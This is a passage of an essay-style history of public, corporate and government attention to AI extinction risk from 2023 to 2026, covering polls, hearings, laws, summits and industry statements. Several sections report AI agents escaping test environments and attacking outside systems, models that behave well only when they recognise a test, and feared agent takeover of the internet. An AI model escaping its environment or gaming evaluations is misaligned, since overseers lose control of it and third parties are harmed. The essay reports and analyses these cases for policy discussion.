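David Krueger proposed a statement short enough for people with different views to sign. He and Critch had complained in 2020 that research agendas seldom discussed existential risk. The Center for AI Safety published the 22-word statement on 30 May. Its signers agreed that the whole world should make it a priority to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction, as it should with dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

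IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) reported more than 350 signers. They included Hinton and Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists Russell, Norvig and Ilya Sutskever, who helped develop OpenAI's GPT models. The center had confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, which avoided the pause letter's problem with false names. Many people from earlier waves also signed, including Kurzweil, Horvitz, Chalmers, Rees and Tallinn. LeCun and Meta's leaders did not sign.

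Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had not signed the pause letter, which would have required them to stop some of their work. The statement was easy to sign because it required nothing specific of them, and some critics suspected that the companies were advertising how powerful their products were. But chief executives who say publicly that their industry might cause human extinction also give regulators a reason to intervene, which few industries have done voluntarily.

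The statement won broad support by leaving out both the remedy and how the extinction might happen. Someone who expected terrorists to use AI to design a plague could sign it without believing that machines would ever take control. Nerlich quotes Rees, for example, in the Independent on 4 June, five days after the statement appeared, as saying that AI was a "pandemic-scale threat" but would not "herald the death of humanity".

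Governments responded quickly. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, shared the statement and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully" at it. The White House press secretary, who had laughed at a question about extinction a few months earlier, now said the country had to reduce AI's risks to enjoy its benefits.

### Two Senate hearings

The US Senate had already begun to take evidence. On 16 May, a Judiciary subcommittee heard from Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had long criticised the field's claims (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Senator Richard Blumenthal opened by discussing the exploitation of personal data, disinformation and inequality. Altman discussed how an agency might license AI systems. According to the law firm Pillsbury, at least four senators, one of them a Republican, supported a new federal agency for AI.

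The same subcommittee came much closer to the subject of takeover at its hearing on 25 July. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023) lists Russell, Bengio and Amodei as the witnesses, all of whom had signed the extinction statement. In his written evidence, Russell described his work of the past decade as addressing the problem of how to "maintain power, forever, over entities that will eventually become more powerful than us" (Russell, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, 2023). Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023) reports that this was the Judiciary Committee's fifth hearing on AI that year. The week before the hearing, the Biden administration had secured voluntary commitments on managing AI's risks.

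Kurzweil had told Congress about superhuman machines in 2003, but only as a side issue in a hearing on nanotechnology. In 2023, the inventors of the AI technology and a company selling it asked senators for rules. They received a great deal of attention, but Congress passed no law. Marcus complained in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that there had been "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action".

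### How large was the surge?

By 8 June 2023, Nerlich had found more than 2,000 articles, but they went back to 2005, so the total covers more than the surge. About 200 were in British newspapers. The first of these, from 2007, had a headline about having "the power of the gods", and the last was about the Americans joining Sunak's summit.

Coverage of AI and talk of an AI apocalypse both rose steeply, which suggests that there were far more articles about takeover in 2023 than in 2015. But it is doubtful that they made up a larger share of AI news, because short-term risks gained more in the Swedish count.

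Opinion polls became common too. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) found about 28 good surveys from that year. The best-known result came from a Reuters/Ipsos poll in May, in which 61% of Americans said AI threatens humanity's future (Daily Maverick, *AI threatens humanity's future, say 61% of Americans*, 2023). Another 22% disagreed, and about 70% of Trump voters were worried, compared with about 60% of Biden voters (The Hill, *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity's future*).

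YouGov asked 1,000 Americans in April how concerned they were that various things would end the human race:

| Possible cause of extinction | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% |
| World war | 66% |
| Pandemic | 53% |
| Climate change | 52% |
| AI | 46% |
| Act of God | 42% |
| Asteroid impact | 37% |
| Inability to have children | 31% |
| Alien invasion | 25% |

A quarter of respondents said they were concerned about aliens, so some of the 46% who said the same about AI were probably reacting to the question. Another hint of this is that fewer people, 43%, were concerned when YouGov asked about the end of the human race in general, before naming any cause.

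People seemed much less alarmed when nobody prompted them with the danger. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,407 adults three days after the extinction statement appeared. It estimated that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed, but that 68% worried little or not at all about AI's effects in their daily lives. AI Impacts reports that fewer than 1% of people named AI as the country's most important problem. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that 23.4% of those who disagreed rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Many others who disagreed considered different threats more urgent.

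Estimates of the chance of extinction are even less reliable. Rethink Priorities found a median of 15% and a mean of 26%, but the most common answer was about 1%. AI Impacts mentions another survey with a median of 1%, and argues that people must really think the chance is well below 15% because they consider several other dangers more serious. This argument assumes that people answer consistently, and YouGov's respondents did not.

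A majority supported a six-month pause in all three versions of YouGov's question. Support was 69% when YouGov first described the letter and its signers' fears, 57% when it gave no arguments, and 60% when it gave arguments from both sides. In July, YouGov asked 1,001 voters about the extinction statement for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 70% agreed with the statement, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

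The year's warnings seem to have done little to increase public fear of extinction. In YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), a poll taken on 20 November, after the summit, 18% and 25% of respondents gave the two most worried answers, slightly less than in April. But general unease about AI had grown. In Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life*, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023.

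Concern about extinction was distinct from unease about AI in daily life. Older people were more uneasy (61% to 42%), but people under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned about extinction. Fear of extinction was also more common among people who often used AI tools (63%) than among those who never did (37%), so unfamiliarity with AI does not fully explain it.

### The distraction objection

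In June 2023, the *Nature* editorial "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" argued that talk about extinction harms people now by drawing attention away from what AI is already doing to them. It said that the image of an all-powerful machine encouraged countries to race to build one, attracted investment and weakened the case for regulation. It also objected that a narrow group of executives and technologists was dominating the debate.

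AI ethics researchers had been making similar complaints for years. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes how Gebru accused people of warning about a technology they were heavily invested in. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted to focus on known problems such as misinformation, biased training data and loss of privacy. A committee of the British House of Lords later took a milder position, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee thought that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, but that nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

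The objection contains two easily confused claims: that the danger of extinction is too speculative to take seriously, and that attention is limited, so even a real danger may be getting too much of it.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) replied mainly to the first. He argued that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. His main example was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could damage its seals. NASA's managers were aiming for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100.

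For AI, Price suggested commercial aviation as a better standard. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, aviation has roughly one accident per 10 million flights. He called this a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the whole species. It isn't clear what in AI corresponds to one flight, since a risk per model differs from a risk per year. But that hardly affects his conclusion if the surveys of AI researchers are anywhere near right, because their median estimate of 5% is 500,000 times that limit.

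Price also considered the objection that his rule would forbid almost anything, since anyone can invent a terrible enough disaster. He answered that the claimed probabilities in this case were far from tiny and came from some of the field's leading scientists. He concluded that the burden of proof fell on those who wanted to dismiss the danger, and that *Nature*'s editors could not have met it.

This is a good reply to people who won't discuss the danger at all. Price was hardly neutral, since he had signed the pause letter and helped found an institute on the subject, but that doesn't affect the argument. The argument does assume that the experts' numbers are meaningful, and the same experts had given forecasts that changed by decades with the wording of the question. His rule also gives little guidance on how to divide a budget. On that, he said only that regulators need to deal with both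 kinds of risk, and that a community working on both together would waste less effort.

Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works for the Future of Life Institute, examined the second claim more closely. They asked whether talk of extinction had really increased investment, put executives in charge of the debate, or led companies and politicians to focus on the future. Investment in generative AI did rise nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. They also pointed out that politicians continued to act on fraud, bias and fake images. They allowed that there could be some trade-offs but found the objection largely unsupported. Their evidence shows that attention to present harms didn't collapse, but not whether it would have grown faster without talk of extinction.

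### Testing it with headlines

An experiment can make that comparison, at least for individual readers. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

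Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the writing style would be the same across groups. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

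The table shows the effects of reading about existential risk. The adjusted P-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many tests that Hoes and Gilardi ran.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
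| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised people's worry about catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the distraction objection were right about individual readers, worry about immediate harms should have fallen. Only one of the six results for immediate harms fits that prediction, a drop of 0.42 in the second experiment that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The third experiment did not replicate this drop. Its figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so they are consistent with a drop of 0.2 but not 0.4. In every group,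 people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

So these experiments are good evidence against a large, immediate distraction effect on readers, but weaker evidence about the effect of a year of news coverage. Participants saw five headlines once, and by 2024 even the control group had lived through the warnings of 2023, which would make any further effect harder to detect. Participants could also rate every risk as more worrying at once, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and ministers have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see chatbots, likewise concludes that the findings leave open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulation.

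### Bletchley Park and the first institutes

The two largest government responses came within days of each other in the autumn, and they treated present harms differently.

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October. It required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, more than any company was known to have used, and to share the results of their safety tests. Its definition of a dangerous model included one that could evade human control by deception. But takeover was a small part of the very long order, which also gave agencies work on concerns about existing AI, including discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs.

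Sunak's summit on 1 and 2 November had a narrower subject, "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and the organisers concentrated on misuse and loss of control. Swoboda and colleagues defend this choice by noting that climate summits also concentrate on global warming and leave out many local kinds of pollution. The comparison is reasonable for one meeting, but less so if that meeting sets the agenda for years. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which they accepted that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to co-operate and meet again, but set no binding limits. Several governments and companies also agreed that governments should help test new models before release.

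The summit took place at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had once worked. Fifty-three years after Good proposed his association, Britain and the United States used the meeting to announce public bodies with roughly the same job. Companies had started a smaller fund of their own the month before:

| Body | What it was for | Initial money |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute, which grew out of a taskforce set up in spring 2023 | Testing advanced models and researching their risks | £100 million, given to the taskforce |
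| US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency | Guidelines and tests for advanced models | Up to $10 million, which Congress approved in March 2024 |
| AI Safety Fund, set up by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several donors | Grants to independent researchers | More than $10 million |

Britain gave a single government body more than ten times what Musk had given in 2015, and that body could hire researchers who might otherwise have gone to the companies. The institutes needed permission from the companies' chief executives to test unreleased models, so it helped that these executives were among the people raising the alarm.

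Neither the British nor the American institute had the legal power to demand access to a model or stop a release. The American institute also had far less money, and much of its work came from Biden's order, which a future president could revoke. Both governments later renamed their institutes.

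## Political retreat and steady public worry, 2024-2025

On Friday 17 November 2023, fifteen days after the Bletchley summit ended, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The board belonged to the original non-profit, which still controlled the business. Staff rebelled, and Altman was back by the following Tuesday. Three of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats: Ilya Sutskever, Tasha McCauley of the RAND Corporation, and Helen Toner of the Georgetown policy institute that Open Philanthropy had paid to start.

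Commentators quickly treated this as a defeat for people who feared AI. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose wrote, "Team Capitalism won. Team Leviathan lost," in a piece that Portside republished as *A.I. Belongs to the Capitalists Now*. Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, compared Altman's fall to Sam Bankman-Fried's a year earlier. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, had supplied many of AI safety's donors and researchers.

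The quarrel probably did not begin over safety. A law firm hired by a committee of the new board read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI's summary of the review, published in March 2024, said the firm blamed a breakdown of trust and found that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Former board members disagreed in public that May, as Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reports. The new board had an interest in what the firm found, but the old board's statement on the day of the firing had also complained about Altman's candour rather than about dangerous products. Roose may therefore have been wrong about the motive but right about the result, since the cautious members did lose their seats.

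### Twenty per cent of the computers

In July 2023 OpenAI had set up a "superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling machines far more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never received anything close to that.

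The promise was also vague. One source said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. The first reading would give the team four times as much computing power as the second. Both readings were based on the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, so the team's share of the total would shrink as OpenAI bought more chips.

Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after the board dispute, while one said it had existed from the start. Both could be true. Sutskever, who had been the only team member with enough influence to argue for the team's share, never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement.

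Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned their team's remaining staff, about 25 people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered that they would put more effort into testing the models under development than into theories about future ones. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports that Google and Meta had also spread their safety staff across other teams, and concludes that people who wanted to slow AI down were in retreat across the industry. Fortune (2024) listed eight more departures from OpenAI by August, including that of John Schulman, one of its founders. Leike and Schulman both went to Anthropic, where some of the work continued.

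### Oxford closes its institute

The University of Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024, a month before OpenAI broke up its team. Despite the timing, the causes of the closure predated that year's retreat. According to the institute's closing statement, the Faculty of Philosophy froze hiring and fundraising there in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts.

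The institute wasn't short of donors. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes a Covid-19 forecasting project that was offered money but could not expand because accepting the grant through the university was too difficult. Staff invented a unit of administrative effort, "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it had taken to get one small grant paid out. The university also had complaints. Staff travelled without risk assessments, and the faculty ended up paying the bill for a SIM card that the institute had bought for a guest and forgotten to cancel.

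The more serious problem was that the institute had outgrown the philosophy faculty that housed it and employed far more non-philosophers than philosophers. The faculty wanted papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued ideas that might improve the world. The affiliation had made the subject respectable in 2005, but it also made the institute's survival depend on the faculty. Open Philanthropy asked the vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy, which only annoyed the university. Ough's account relies heavily on former staff, because the faculty's chair declined to comment and the university gave only a general statement. But the 2020 freeze came well before the lull, so fading interest in AI risk can't explain it.

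### The veto and the repeal

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, including having a way to shut a model down. It would also have created a state board to oversee these developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", but he had two main objections to the bill. He argued that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting. The first objection is a reason to regulate more models, not to leave the largest ones unregulated. The second is a good objection if the worry is a faulty program in a hospital, but a poor one if the worry is takeover, because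 a machine able to escape control would be dangerous wherever it was installed.

Newsom also pointed to guidance the US AI Safety Institute was developing, but within nine months the institute had a new name and a narrower mission. The Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm, one of the bill's sponsors, called the veto a dangerous gamble but said in a California State Senate press release that the movement was just getting started.

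The retreat was much more complete in Washington. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, according to the National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain*. Three days later, the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and told officials to find and undo anything done under Biden's order that stood in the way. The new order cited competitiveness and national security and did not discuss whether machines might escape control. A former defence intelligence official quoted in The Washington Times (2025) welcomed the end of an order that "AI doomers & decels" had worked for ("decels" are people who want to slow technology down). That exaggerates their role, since most of Biden's order was about other subjects.

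### Paris and two new names

The governments that had met at Bletchley met again in Paris in February 2025, at a summit the French hosts called an "action" summit. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that his subject was "AI opportunity" and not safety, the theme at Bletchley (Roll Call transcript, 2025). He added that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). His main target was European regulation, which he said could cripple a growing industry (Los Angeles Times, *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*, 2025).

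Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, took the change of name as a sign that other countries were coming to share Vance's view. That was only partly right, because dropping bias left the institute more room to work on loss of control, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research.

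The American change went further. The Conference Board had pointed out in January that repealing Biden's order did not abolish the US institute, which had a separate legal basis. In June the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. The risks it listed all involve people using AI to cause harm, and did not include takeover.

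### What carried on

Both institutes kept testing new models under voluntary agreements with the companies. The International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley, came out in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and 96 experts contributed. Some of them thought loss of control was implausible and others thought it was likely, but governments now had a standing process for reviewing the evidence, loosely modelled on the one for climate change.

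Companies also kept writing safety frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen of them had promised to publish the level of danger at which they would stop developing or releasing a model if they couldn't make it safe. These frameworks turned Wiener's worry into something companies could act on, because each company had to say beforehand what it would look for. But each company chose its own thresholds, ran its own tests and could rewrite its framework later.

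California then turned part of this into law. Newsom had asked a group of academics for advice after vetoing SB 1047, and he signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state within 15 days and protect employees who raise concerns. The law covers catastrophic risks from a model that evades its developer's control, so takeover is a small part of it. It dropped the most contentious parts of SB 1047, including the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. A company with a weak framework can therefore comply by publishing and following it.

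### A book and a call for a ban

Two attempts to revive public alarm that autumn asked for far more than SB 53 did. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that because engineers train modern AI systems by rewarding behaviour, instead of designing them line by line, a system may acquire goals that merely happened to produce good behaviour during training. Evolution similarly gave people a taste for sweet food, which they now satisfy with calorie-free sweeteners. Yudkowsky and Soares argued that a machine far more capable than people would pursue such goals at people's expense. They wanted an international treaty to stop work on such machines, under which nobody could run more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without inspectors watching.

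The book sold well enough in a single week to reach the New York Times bestseller list, though that doesn't show a lasting readership. Reviewers were divided. In The Atlantic, the science writer Adam Becker dismissed superintelligence as a fantasy that distracts from the harm the industry already does. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, took the danger seriously but thought the book relied too heavily on an analogy with evolution. He argued that developers, unlike evolution, can examine a system, retrain it and test it as it gradually improves. His objection is strong if progress is gradual, but weaker if a system can recognize tests and behave well only during them.

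The Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Unlike the six-month pause requested in the 2023 letter, this ban had no end date, which made it closer to Bill Joy's relinquishment. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed, along with Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. More than 100,000 people had signed by the end of the year. The heads of the leading AI companies had signed the 2023 extinction statement but did not sign this one. Several of them were openly trying to build superintelligence.

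### What the polls found

News coverage in this period dealt mostly with other risks. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to sort articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, by the risks they described. Social, economic and environmental risks received the most coverage overall. Right-leaning American outlets gave the most attention to misuse. The researchers could retrieve only 31,252 of the 178,172 articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls, and they combined almost three years of coverage, so their ranking can't show whether coverage of takeover was declining.

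Polls give a better idea of the trend. YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will end the human race. The figure for late 2024 comes from MarketingProfs, which reported on the same series:

| Date of poll | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November to December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

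Worry about extinction fell by ten points, then rose most of the way back while the American government was dismantling Biden's AI policy. The fall is too large to be chance. The rise from March to June is less certain, because each poll of about 1,100 people has a margin of error of roughly four points, so the margin on the difference between two polls is nearly six. General unease rose more clearly, as the share of people who expected AI to have a negative effect on society went from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025.

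The most alarming result came in October 2025, when Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 American adults how likely various predictions were to come true "at some point in the future". Some 53% thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% that people would lose control of it. The poll began the day after the Statement on Superintelligence appeared, but probably few respondents had heard of it.

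Other answers in the same poll suggest that many people hadn't thought hard about the question. While 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for people to control, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, so at least 24% must have thought both likely. Only 47% expected AI's effect on humanity to be mostly negative, fewer than the 53% who thought it likely to destroy humanity. The question about predictions seems to have offered no "not sure" option, so undecided people had to choose a side. It also asked how likely extinction was, not how worried people were, so the 53% can't extend the series in the table.

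People gave other reasons when they could answer in their own words. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), based on responses from more than 10,000 Americans, found that those who called AI unsafe mainly mentioned wrong information, misuse by bad actors, and too little control and regulation. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found that 48.6% thought AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 34.7% thought it that risky for the average American.

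### Downs and a lull led by governments

Downs expected interest to decline once people realised what they would have to give up for a solution. That describes the governments of 2024 and 2025 fairly well. Newsom worried that regulation would curtail innovation and Vance that it would cripple an industry, and neither had to show that the danger had gone away. Ordinary Americans had nothing obvious to lose from the regulation of a few large companies, so they had less reason to change their minds.

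This is consistent with Downs's cycle, which was about attention. Politicians can safely ignore a worry that people express to pollsters but seldom think about. But the polls suggest that political attention can fade without the public becoming less afraid.

His claim that institutions "almost always persist" was only partly right. Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months, and OpenAI's superalignment team lasted ten. Both depended on leaders who could withdraw their support at will. The two government institutes, which had their own staff and legal basis, survived with new names and different tasks. Peters and Hogwood had found that this was usual for American agencies.

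SB 53 is better evidence for Downs's other claim, that a problem which has been through the cycle gets more attention afterwards than one the public hasn't discovered. California passed it during the lull, two years after the peak. It also had some protection from the Senate, which had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against stopping states from regulating AI. But in December, three weeks before SB 53 was due to take effect, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

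## The surge of September 2026

People inside the AI companies kept warning about AI in early 2026, but few outsiders took much notice. In January Dario Amodei wrote a 38-page essay warning of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would damage civilisation unless people acted quickly (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). In February Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team and wrote that "the world is in peril". His post on X drew about a million views in two days (Lichtenberg, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, 2026). Seven months later a less prominent researcher left the same company with much the same message, and his post drew more than a hundred times as many views.

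In April Anthropic had restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking, and asked them to use it to secure their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws but a less certain gain in finding them. OpenAI had obtained a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow and are the subject of one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI had also disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and attacked other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a site where programmers store code.

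Wiener and Good had to argue from fables and imagined machines. Campaigners could now point to recorded cases of AI systems doing harm that nobody had asked for, though none of these cases was a takeover.

### What the companies' employees asked for

On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signers at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171. The signers wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities could then outgrow people's ability to understand or control it. Good made this argument in 1965, and one signer, Leo Gao of OpenAI, used his phrase "intelligence explosion" in a personal comment.

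They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not yet ask anyone to slow down, whereas the pause letter of 2023 had asked the laboratories to stop at once. Each company and country, they wrote, was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and the means of slowing down together did not exist.

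The signers were also closer to the decisions than most of the signers in 2023. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Jan Leike and John Schulman, who had left OpenAI in 2024. Meta's leaders had not signed the 2023 extinction statement. Still, companies could easily accept the new statement because it called only for government action.

### The resignation

On Tuesday 8 September (Huamani, Associated Press, 2026), Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving superintelligence. In further posts quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026),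 he predicted systems that could "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources".

The post had over 115 million views by the next day and 159 million by 10 September, when Newton (2026) wrote about it in *The AI safety vibe shift*. These figures don't measure how many people saw the post, since one person can add several views by scrolling past it repeatedly. To counter any suspicion that the warning was a way of advertising Anthropic's products, Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left the company two months before any of his shares would have vested.

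Coxon's former colleagues then backed him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, wrote that he and others earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, and said that Anthropic, though trying its best, still had no plan for aligning a superintelligence. That post drew 41 million views. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at the company, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

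Hubinger's figure was high even by his field's standards. The median estimate in Grace and colleagues' surveys was 5%, and that covered any extremely bad outcome, with no ten-year limit. Hubinger's number is best read as a statement of how worried he was, because he did not derive it from a model or from past cases. His admission that Anthropic had no plan carries more weight, because he was in a position to know.

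Politicians responded within two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and a former Treasury minister in Britain proposed an international treaty on superintelligence. On 10 September Senator Josh Hawley, also a Republican, opened an inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face. Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026) reported on 11 September that President Trump's priority was staying ahead of China.

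### Nine hours on a Saturday

Amodei published a second essay at 10 a.m. Washington time on 12 September. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company had stayed out of earlier joint calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. "that we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at 7 p.m. that the details needed work but the direction was correct. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that these four laboratories rarely agree on anything.

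Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first, he wrote, was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which had done little damage. He thought a group of agents with the same faults and greater abilities could be catastrophic, and he worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet by infecting huge numbers of computers.

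His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that its own employees have, permanently. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

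Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. Amodei compared it to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. The comparison slightly overstates the evaluators' authority, because a bank supervisor has the backing of a regulator with legal powers, while an evaluator at an AI company needs the company's permission until a law requires access. Examining the training process is still a real improvement on what the government institutes agreed with the companies in 2023, which was mostly to test models before release. Evidence from training can also help catch a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

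The second and third steps are harder. Amodei accepted that companies in democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, since otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. He also hoped to gain "an extra year or two" for alignment research, which the second step can provide only if the lead is at least that long. If it is shorter, gaining that time depends on the third step, about which he was least confident. And if the dangerous systems were 6 to 12 months away, there was little time to negotiate either step.

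Amodei also explained that he had not supported a pause in 2023 because that year's models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively. Studying them for signs of misalignment, he argued, would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". This argument is reasonable for laboratory work but less convincing for the pause letter's other requests, such as regulators, audits and liability rules. People could have worked on these without more capable models, and all of them would have been useful by 2026.

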